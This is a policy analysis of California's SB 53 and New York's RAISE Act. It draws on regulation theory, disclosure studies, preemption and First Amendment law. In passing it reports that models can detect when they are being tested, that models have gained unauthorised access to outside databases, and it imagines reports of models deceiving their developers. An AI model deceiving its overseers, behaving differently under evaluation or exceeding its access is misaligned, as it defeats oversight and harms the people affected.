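Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) sets out a theory from the sociology of law about how regulated companies come to supply the content of the law that governs them, based on how American employers responded to civil rights law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left much unclear about what an employer had to do to comply. Employers filled the gap with policies, complaint procedures and diversity programmes, which spread from one company to the next as lawyers and personnel specialists told companies what the law demanded. Managers recast legal ideals as matters of good management, which Edelman calls the managerialization of law. When employees sued, courts increasingly treated these measures as a sign that the employer had complied.

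By then, employers had shaped the meaning of the law meant to constrain them. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, because the law's content comes from inside the field it regulates. Hetzler, in a review of *Working Law*, quotes her as saying that the programmes are "little more than cosmetic compliance" and often exist alongside discrimination.

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec, in a comment accompanying the publisher's description of Edelman's book, names three conditions that encourage this process: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries. All three seem to apply here. Neither state defined "expert-level assistance". Outcomes are harder to measure than in employment, where a court can look at figures for hiring and pay. Catastrophes are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence that a framework works. Law firms are already acting as intermediaries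 by publishing guides for developers on what the two laws require.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI governance inside companies, uses Waldman's work on privacy law to make a similar argument. When a law is vague and mostly prescribes processes, a company's own lawyers and compliance staff are the first to decide what it means. Regulators, who have no specific requirements to apply, then come to accept the company's structures as evidence of compliance. The study concludes that AI policy is subject to legal endogeneity. Because it appeared before either state passed its law, its conclusion is a prediction when applied to SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

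The theory doesn't fit perfectly, because the employers Edelman studied were responding to an existing law, whereas AI companies wrote frameworks first and legislatures then adopted the form. That makes the industry's influence more direct. But Title VII prohibited discrimination, so courts that deferred to employers gave up a standard they could have applied. SB 53 has no equivalent safety standard for companies to weaken. They could still weaken the duty to comply with their frameworks, for example if a judge accepted the existence of a review committee as proof that a company had followed its procedures, without asking what the committee did.

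Scholars also disagree about whether such structures are always useless. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that managerialization isn't always harmful, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) leaves open when symbolic structures might be effective. A safety officer appointed for appearances may still object to a release.

### Does disclosure work?

Much of what the two laws require is disclosure, and the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that such rules routinely fail. Their point, as Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, is that most people find the flood of mandatory information neither understandable nor useful. American home loans, for instance, come with 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and do little to curb predatory lending.

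This objection largely doesn't apply to safety frameworks, because nobody expects ordinary chatbot users to read them. Stelling and colleagues list a more expert audience: regulators, investors, companies that build products on the models, and researchers looking for gaps in safety methods. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend designing disclosure rules to serve intermediaries such as journalists and academics, who can explain the documents to everyone else.

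Expert readers still need some way to act on what they learn. Shen and colleagues cite research by Archon Fung and others, which found that disclosure works when it changes what readers do, which in turn changes what the disclosing company does. That is a problem for catastrophic risk, because most of the people a biological attack would kill aren't choosing between AI companies. An investor who understands that a framework is weak might buy the shares anyway, since most of the harm would fall on others. An attorney general can't sue a company for having an unambitious framework. A legislature can respond with a stricter law, and that may be the most promising way for these disclosures to have an effect.

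Shen and colleagues write mainly about AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data. They identify three fallacies in laws of this kind, each a gap between what the law promises and what it delivers.

The first, the specification gap, is the gap between a law's goal and the information it requires. An author who wants to know whether a company trained on her book needs some way to query the training data, but AB 2013 requires only general facts, such as whether the data include copyrighted material. An early version of the bill required "a description" of the data, and after objections from industry this became "a high-level summary".

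The enforcement gap is the difference between a rule as written and as applied. Advocates of AI disclosure often cite food labels as a model, so the paper examines how well those labels work. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, so enforcement would likely come through California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

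The last gap is the impact gap, between accurate information and any change in what companies do. Customers can't punish bad data practices if every good model depends on them. Companies can also comply while disclosing little. OpenAI's document under AB 2013 is short and general, and Google posted one brief statement covering services from advertising to YouTube to Gemini. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues judge that none of the documents would really change how companies handle data. xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and compels speech.

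These gaps carry over to safety frameworks to different degrees. The specification gap carries over in part. SB 53 requires more specific material than AB 2013, including the results of risk assessments for each new model, but it requires only summaries. Readers may learn that a model stayed below a threshold but not how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities, which makes the result difficult to interpret.

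On paper, SB 53 has much stronger enforcement than AB 2013. It names the attorney general as enforcer, and its maximum penalty of $1 million is 400 times as high. It also protects safety employees who report violations, which matters because Shen and colleagues expect that checks on data disclosures may have to begin with complaints from people who know the facts. But compliance with either law is hard to verify, because outsiders can't easily confirm a company's claims about its training data or internal tests from the finished model. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, enforcement of SB 53 will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

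The impact gap is the one that applies least to SB 53. A developer meets its duty under AB 2013 once it posts an adequate summary. SB 53 also requires a large developer to do what its framework describes, so the law could change the company's behaviour even if nobody read the document. The case against disclosure doesn't apply to that duty, though the duty's value still depends on what the company chose to write.

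### Reassurance and displacement

A weak law may be no better than none if it makes people stop asking for a stronger one. Governor Newsom's office (2025) announced SB 53 as a measure "helping build public trust". Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) doubts that the law has earned any trust. The essay argues that a similar law would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster but would have created "an appearance of regulatory oversight". It also suggests that politicians and companies might settle for such a law because disclosure, though it takes money and executives' time, doesn't threaten the companies' business as a ban on releasing unsafe models would.

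The evidence that the laws falsely reassure the public is thin. An essay from Stanford Law School points out that financial disclosure didn't prevent the crash of 2008 and that nutrition labels haven't solved obesity. These examples show that disclosure is not enough by itself, but not that it made people complacent or did no good. The essay offers no evidence about what the public has come to believe since SB 53 passed.

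The claim that disclosure displaces stricter rules has better support, at least in New York. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required reasonable safety protocols and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The chapter amendment replaced those requirements with much of California's wording. SB 53 was a ready-made alternative for anyone who wanted a milder law, though industry lobbying may explain the change just as well.

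California's history gives the argument less support. Wiener wrote SB 53 after a stricter bill, SB 1047, had been vetoed, so disclosure did not displace it. Disclosure hasn't ended demand for stricter rules either, since Illinois has passed a law requiring independent audits and New York legislators have proposed one. A federal law modelled on SB 53 would be a greater danger if it also overrode state laws, because it could remove those stricter rules.

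### Empty or weak

The Ars Technica article *California’s newly signed AI law* comes closest to saying that SB 53 changes nothing for companies, as opposed to too little. It describes the law's protections as "largely voluntary beyond basic reporting requirements", which overlooks companies' duty to comply with their own safety frameworks.

Most of the detailed criticism of SB 53 is that it is weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls it "a good first step" and accepts that it holds developers legally accountable for their own commitments, but also quotes Newsom's admission that the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law a "foundational but limited regulatory regime", and the companion essay gives it an average of 1.75 out of 5 on four principles of AI oversight.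 That average means little, because one of the principles concerns the handling of training data, which SB 53 wasn't meant to regulate. The reasons for the score on the safety principle are more persuasive, especially that SB 53 doesn't ban developers from releasing a model that fails their own evaluation.

The text of the laws plainly sets no minimum standards, but several of the critics' other claims depend on facts examined below. Whether the laws merely repeat existing practice depends on how their duties compare with the 2025 frameworks, and whether they push companies to promise less depends on how those frameworks have changed since. The claim that companies got the law they wanted depends on who asked for which changes to the bills. The duty to comply will deter much less than the text suggests if the states can't discover that a company has broken its framework, and the incident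 reports will be of little use if they miss events like the AI hacks of 2026.

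## The view that the laws are real regulation

Supporters of the two laws can accept that neither sets a minimum standard for a safety framework and still call them real regulation. They argue that a company now faces a penalty for breaking a promise it used to be free to break. They also argue that the laws will give legislators the evidence they need to write better rules later.

### From promise to duty

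After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of scholars how California should govern frontier AI. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025, three months before he signed SB 53. It pointed out that if a company released a model without following its own safety policy, it might break no law, even if doing so clearly created a risk. SB 53 made following that policy a legal duty for large frontier developers.

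The legal duty to follow a safety framework may matter most to the companies' employees. Bommasani and colleagues noted that many whistleblower laws protect employees mainly when they report a violation of the law. A safety tester who complained in 2025 that her employer had skipped a promised test would have been reporting a breach of company policy, which those laws might not have covered. Skipping the test now violates SB 53, so the law's protection for covered employees extends to the same complaint. The duty therefore does more than expose companies to a fine, because it also protects the people most likely to notice a breach.

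The laws also make it harder for a company to drop a commitment quietly. A large frontier developer must keep a framework and publish its reasons for any material change, whereas before the laws it could have edited its website and said nothing. Suppose a developer has promised to stop training if a model reaches some threshold, and it wants to delete the promise because a rival has pulled ahead. It may do so, but it must explain why. If it says instead that new research has made the pause unnecessary, it risks breaking the ban on false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If it gives the real reason, journalists, legislators and its own staff will read it.

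Wiener's promise of a level playing field rests on an argument about competition. A developer that spends three months on safety tests loses ground to one that spends three weeks, so careful companies have reason to want a law that binds everyone. SB 53 levels the field only in part, because it holds each company to its own promises. A company that promised three months of testing must still wait longer than a rival that promised three weeks, unless it publishes a weaker framework.

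Some people who are wary of detailed rules support this approach. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. He also credits mandated transparency with holding developers to their safety commitments.

### Trust but verify

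Bommasani and colleagues argue that because so little is known, governments should begin with rules that produce evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reporting. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but one that waits for strong evidence may be too late to prevent the harm. The paper calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. Under its "trust but verify" approach, the state relies on developers' expertise because they know the most about their own models, but someone independent checks their claims.

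Bommasani and colleagues draw on the history of the tobacco and oil industries. In the 1950s, independent studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but the companies told the public that the science was uncertain. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a single line of warning on each packet. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues don't attribute the same motives to AI companies. They argue that a company can hold the best evidence that its product is harmful and have good reasons to keep it private.

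AI companies still have much to disclose. Bommasani and colleagues cite an index that rated major developers' openness in 2024, with average scores of 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about efforts to reduce them. Incident reports could also show legislators where to act first. If Cal OES received a dozen reports of models deceiving their developers and none of stolen weights, the legislature would have a reason to start with rules on monitoring.

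But the history of tobacco supports verification at least as strongly as disclosure, because the companies cast doubt on evidence that was already public. Bommasani and colleagues say that transparency is not enough without independent checks. SB 53 adopted much of what they discussed, including published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but it does not require outside assessment, so it relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report.

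A second report, published on 10 November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, defends the approach after almost a year of experience. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that risks which were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented, since models have exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They see the law as a first step that can provide evidence for later policy. They say California still has to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the state gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also say that early choices in implementing the law, such as how detailed frameworks should be, will shape how the state manages these risks for years.

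Singer and colleagues say the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. This overstates what SB 53 does, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out.

Their report is also not an outside evaluation. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 group, helped write the second. The Carnegie report discloses where its contributors have gone since they did the work:

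- Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, which supported SB 53 and has to comply with it;
- Michael Chen is at Cal OES;
- Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins are at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder;
- Marta Ziosi is at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute;
- Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is at OpenAI.

The most detailed defence of "trust but verify" therefore comes from people who helped to design it, some of whom now work for the companies it covers or for the state office that receives the companies' reports. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, and Chen's move may help California carry out the law well.

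The argument also depends on someone using the evidence. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, is fairly friendly to the law, but its *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly risk summaries could become a formality. Developers have to file them even when nothing has changed, and the state will learn little from them unless Cal OES analyses them and shares its findings. Outside researchers can't do this analysis instead, because the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

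### Rules that companies write for themselves

The idea of making companies obey their own rules predates AI regulation. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed it in 1982 under the name "enforced self-regulation", and developed it with the legal scholar Ian Ayres in a 1992 book. Under this model, each company writes rules suited to its business, a regulator approves them, and the state punishes the company if it breaks them. The rationale is that companies know their operations better than officials do, and that managers are more likely to follow rules they think are reasonable.

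SB 53 and the RAISE Act follow this design except that they do not require a regulator's approval. This is a large omission, because approval lets an official send back a weak set of rules. Under the two laws, a developer whose framework promises only to "consider appropriate measures" has to publish that promise and keep it, but does not have to persuade a regulator that it is good enough.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a broader family of rules that includes enforced self-regulation. It classifies rules by whether they intervene when a company plans, acts or produces results. A technology-based rule dictates an action, such as requiring every developer to keep its model weights on computers with no internet connection. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum success rate for attackers who try to get weapons advice from a model. A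 management-based rule makes the company study its own risks and plan for them, and may also make it follow the plan. The two state laws are mostly management-based.

A good example is HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), a food safety system that the US Department of Agriculture made compulsory for meat and poultry plants in 1996. Each plant lists what could go wrong at every stage of production, finds the points where it can control those hazards, and sets its own limit for each point. It then monitors those points, records the results, and corrects the process when a result is outside its limit. The government doesn't approve the plan in advance, but inspectors may read the plan and all the records and take their own samples. AI safety frameworks have the same basic structure, with capability thresholds in place of the limits.

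Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to show what such a law has to do. A company first decides whether to pay for planning. After planning, it learns M, the amount it would gain or lose by carrying out the plan. If it doesn't carry out the plan, its expected penalty is P, the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A company that cares only about money will carry out the plan if M is greater than −P, meaning that any loss from doing so is smaller than the expected penalty.

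The model is a decent argument for the state laws. The leading developers wrote frameworks before they were required to, so they needed little pressure to plan. They are more likely to need it later, when keeping a promise becomes expensive, and a duty to comply applies at that stage. But the pressure has to be strong enough. Suppose a promised round of tests would delay a release at a cost of $5 million, and the company sees a 20% chance of paying SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation. The expected penalty is $200,000, so the fine alone wouldn't persuade it to run the tests. Bad publicity and angry employees might, but they would have had some influence without a law too.

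Coglianese and Lazer also use the model to explain how a duty to comply can backfire. They imagine a company considering a study of its own processes. The study has a 10% chance of revealing a saving worth $1 million, so its average value is $100,000, and the company will do it if it costs less than that. If the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a hazard that the regulator will force the company to fix for $2 million, its average value falls to minus $100,000, and the company is better off skipping the study. An AI developer could reason the same way about a test that might trigger its own promise to halt a release.

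Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a government that makes companies follow their plans must at least regulate the planning too. The state laws do this to some extent. A framework must explain how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, and the developer must then do what it says, but the laws don't require the tests to be good.

### Do the conditions hold?

Coglianese and Lazer expect management-based rules to be most useful when companies differ from one another or change quickly, and when the government can't easily measure the results it cares about. Even then, the rules will work only if the regulator can check companies' planning, their follow-through or both. Which of these it needs to check depends on what companies would do without being told.

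Frontier AI fits the first condition because the technology changes very fast. Coglianese and Lazer count change over time as a kind of variety, because it makes fixed technical rules outdated. A law that had prescribed particular tests in 2023 would have been out of date by the time SB 53 passed. The developers vary far less than the thousands of plants covered by HACCP, since there are few of them and METR found that their frameworks mostly share a basic structure.

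The small number of developers also weakens one reason for not requiring approval. Coglianese and Lazer say that approving plans in advance becomes too expensive when a regulator oversees too many sites, which seems to be why the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't do it for fish processors while its better-funded Canadian counterpart does. A state reviewing perhaps a dozen frameworks would not have that problem, so the theory gives less support to leaving approval out than the laws' supporters might like. The state would still need staff who understood the frameworks, and it might approve bad ones or delay good ones.

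Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, because catastrophes are too rare to count and other ways of measuring the risk are poor. Bommasani and colleagues call current methods of evaluating models "nascent and ad hoc". They also report evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a good result may not predict how a model behaves in use. Chemical plants pose a similar problem, since serious accidents are rare and no laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely.

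The third condition is the doubtful one. Coglianese and Lazer argue that to enforce a company's own plan, a regulator needs access to the data behind the plan, the expertise to judge whether the plan fits the data, and a way to check that the company follows it. California and New York receive summaries and published documents, which fall well short of that. Whether the states can check what they are told is a separate question. AI changes fast, and its results are hard to measure. Those features make management-based rules attractive, but they also make it hard for an official to say what good management is, and no amount of funding would remove that difficulty.

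### The record in other fields

Food safety improved after HACCP began. The Department of Agriculture found that salmonella became 10 to 60 per cent less common in meat and poultry, depending on the product. Between 1996 and 2001, the combined rate of illness from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23 per cent. Other changes could explain part of the improvement, since these are before-and-after comparisons. The department also set performance standards for salmonella and E. coli alongside HACCP, so even the real gains may not be due to planning.

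The department had inspectors at every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was sound. When officials reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, they found significant violations at 44, of which 42 had not fully analysed their hazards. The FDA visited fish processors about once a year and usually examined one product line, and about half the time that line was not running. Three years after the FDA's rules took effect, most fish processors' plans still violated them. AI regulators should expect the same difficulty, since a weak risk assessment is much harder to spot than a missing one.

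The figures on chemical accidents are harder to interpret. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators began requiring companies to analyse how their chemical processes could fail. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first of these federal rules dates from 1992, halfway through that period.

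The best evidence comes from laws on toxic chemicals, because some states passed them and others did not. In the 1990s, 14 states began to require factories to review their processes and set goals and procedures for reducing the risks from toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, followed just over 31,000 factories across the country and compared those covered by such laws with those that were not. The covered factories cut their toxic releases by more, measured in total pounds, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. Using the other factories as a comparison rules out explanations that apply everywhere, such as a national recession or a new federal rule. It can't fully rule out that the states that passed these laws were already different.

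Fung and O'Rourke report that releases of the chemicals on the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories publish what they emit, fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995. They credit publication, which let citizens and campaigners put pressure on the worst polluters. Releases were falling in general, so a comparison is needed to judge how much publication contributed. This is still some of the best support for laws that rely on disclosure. But the inventory gives pounds of named chemicals, which lets anyone rank two factories in a way that isn't possible for two safety frameworks.

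The inventory also relies on what factories report about themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of state pollution-prevention programmes, found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution. It also warns that when regulators get better at monitoring, reported releases may rise or fall, depending on whether the regulators can verify the reports. A factory that has been under-reporting may start to report accurately, so its figures rise while its pollution stays the same. Similarly, a rise in reported AI incidents after 2026 could reflect more dangerous models or more honest reporting.

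Toxic chemical laws were a favourable test for this kind of regulation because chemicals cost money, and a factory that studies its waste will often find a way to reduce it and save. Massachusetts requires companies to write plans but not to follow them, and about 80% of the plants in one survey carried out at least some of their projects anyway. Even with the incentive to save money, Coglianese and Nash judged in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that the results were unlikely to be large or reliable enough for environmental protection to rely mainly on planning rules.

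An AI developer loses money and gives its rivals time to catch up when it keeps its most important promises, such as withholding a model that crosses a threshold. It therefore has much less reason than a factory to carry out its plan voluntarily, so the California and New York laws will need to be tougher than the Massachusetts law. They are tougher in that they make frameworks public and binding.

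## The view that the states have gone too far

Some critics agree that SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind AI companies, and object to them for that reason. They say that state rules multiply costs, that frontier AI should be left to the federal government, that regulation protects the biggest companies, and that a state should not make a company publish its opinions about risk.

### A patchwork of rules

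Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, is one of the main advocates of a single national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his remarks to a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026. He pointed to online safety laws that require a service to check its users' ages but restrict the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. He also worried that states would define AI products differently, and that smaller businesses would leave a state where compliance became too difficult.

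The argument is strongest for frontier models. Companies don't train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state's rule on testing would in effect apply everywhere. Each additional state could then require more paperwork about the same tests without improving them. If ten states each required an incident report, a developer might have to meet ten deadlines while still trying to contain the incident.

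CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers state AI laws of every kind. It isn't evidence about SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since a few developers filing safety reports are unlikely to slow a hospital or a bank that wants to use AI.

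New York has also already addressed much of the complaint. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing, and it counted harm from 100 deaths or serious injuries rather than 50, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Lobbyists asked for a text closer to SB 53 for uniformity and largely got it, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*. Governor Hochul called the result a "unified benchmark".

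A developer can now satisfy both states with one detailed framework and one set of incident deadlines, reporting ordinary incidents within 72 hours and warning an authority within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's registration and fees add a burden but don't conflict with California's law. The age checks in Schruers's example are a worse problem, because obeying one rule makes it harder to obey the other.

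The worry about future laws is more convincing. Illinois will require audits, DIGIT can add reporting duties, and New York's legislators are already considering a stricter law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill, HB 286, used the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds and 15-day deadline as SB 53, but also required a child protection plan for chatbots with a million monthly users. States seem to be copying the same basic rules and then adding to them, so the differences between their laws are modest today but could grow.

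### Is frontier AI a national matter?

A model trained in California could help someone release a pathogen in Ohio. The federal government also has classified knowledge about weapons and the power to negotiate with other countries, which California and New York lack. Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator who wrote Utah's bill, accepts part of this argument but opposes broad federal preemption. He told the same panel that states should keep authority over matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's online safety, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

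The legal argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that a state may not unduly burden that commerce even where Congress has passed no law. Davis Wright Tremaine expects opponents to say that New York's standards effectively dictate how a developer manages its model around the world.

New York's law is somewhat less vulnerable to this objection than California's because it covers only models with some link to the state. Defenders of both laws can also argue that developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, so neither state is imposing its design on the rest of the country.

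The best reply to the broader argument is that Congress could have passed a law on frontier AI and hasn't. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she said the federal government was lagging behind. If catastrophic risk is a national problem, Congress has a good reason to legislate, but it doesn't follow that states should wait until it does.

### What the executive order can do

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress can say in a statute that it is overriding state rules, or a court can find that a state rule conflicts with a federal one, for instance because a company can't obey both. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law through its regulations, but only with authority from Congress.

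President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to contest the states' AI rules. States whose rules count as "onerous" also lose access to part of the money in BEAD, a federal broadband grant programme.

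An order of this kind can direct federal officials to challenge state laws in court and threaten states' grants, but it can't cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has argued since the week of the signing that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take the same view of the California and New York laws and say that preempting them would generally require an act of Congress.

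In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement mainly announces how an agency reads the law, and a court may disagree.

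Federal pressure can work without a court ruling. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder law based on notices, before a judge had decided either case. The White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Other factors may have influenced both states, but a small state has good reason to avoid a fight with the federal government.

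California and New York have not backed down in this way. New York did soften its law in March 2026, but Hochul and the legislature had agreed on the changes before she signed the law. Broadband Breakfast's 29 November 2026 account of the federal campaign mentions the suits over Colorado's law but none over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### Where Congress stands

Congress has considered overriding state AI laws but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill with a three-year freeze (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims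 To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That month 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Fiefia, who signed it, later said that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act falls into those areas, so the bill's effect on them depends largely on how the final text treats laws already in force. The bill would not affect general laws, protections for minors, or rules for those who deploy or use AI.

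On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption". A federal floor displaces only weaker state rules, while a ceiling also displaces stricter ones. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, New York's 72-hour deadline would survive under a floor but not under a ceiling.

Comparing whole laws would be harder. If New York required reports on four kinds of incident within 72 hours, and Congress required reports on ten kinds within a week, it wouldn't be obvious which law was more protective, and the bill or a court would have to settle it. Companies might also see little benefit in a floor, since it would leave in place the stricter state rules they most want to escape.

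Obernolte has not supported the revised bill so far. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. The revised bill would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Trahan had not released its full text by the end of November.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. Their majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, make a federal ceiling on state rules less likely. But they are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and the White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard". At the panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers expected some movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive. If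 they are right, New York's law will take effect on 1 January with no federal statute blocking it.

### Who can afford the rules

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, argues that safety rules can become a "moat" around established companies. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that staff, technology, internal policies and review committees slow development. A newcomer must pay for these before it has much revenue, while a large developer already has them. OpenAI made the same point in a 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, when it wanted fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

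Kimura was talking about the stricter rules that OpenAI asked California for in August 2026, and what would happen if they eventually applied to more companies. His argument is weaker as an objection to the current laws, which put the expensive duties on established companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Frontier developers below that threshold have only light duties and face no fines under these laws, and most start-ups aren't covered at all because they build on other companies' models.

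A smaller version of the problem remains for developers just above the threshold. Suppose that writing a framework, carrying it out and documenting it costs $6 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a developer that earns $600 million and 0.03% for one that earns $20 billion. New York's law doesn't say how to divide DIGIT's costs among developers, so its fees could widen the gap if DIGIT charged them all the same amount. But a company with $600 million in revenue is not an early-stage team, and it could have anticipated crossing the threshold.

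Kimura said that OpenAI's proposal could give the company an advantage over competitors and still be necessary to protect people from more capable models.

### Forced opinions about risk

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies can rely on it. Critics object that SB 53 and the RAISE Act make a developer publicly discuss how its product might contribute to mass death, using the state's definition of the danger. A developer that considers these scenarios far-fetched still has to publish a framework about them.

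xAI has made this kind of argument in court against AB 2013, the California law on summaries of training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, warns that its theories, if courts accepted them, would call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question too. They would also threaten ordinary disclosure rules in finance, health and the environment, which is one reason to doubt that courts will accept them in full.

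A lot depends on which of three tests a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain them as follows:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
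- Zauderer review, named after a Supreme Court case, is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and most of them survive.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has become stricter about what qualifies for the lenient tests. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they moderated content in categories chosen by the state, including hate speech and misinformation. A lower court had upheld the requirement under *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. It suggested that a state could still require a company to disclose its existing moderation policies.

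In another case the court blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children and on how they would reduce them. The judges objected that businesses would have to "opine on" those risks. On its face, SB 53 requires something similar of AI developers.

The court's latest ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (9 November 2026), concerned two California climate laws. By two votes to one, the judges let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. They treated these figures as factual commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. But they held that the state probably can't make companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or publish reports on their financial risks from climate change.

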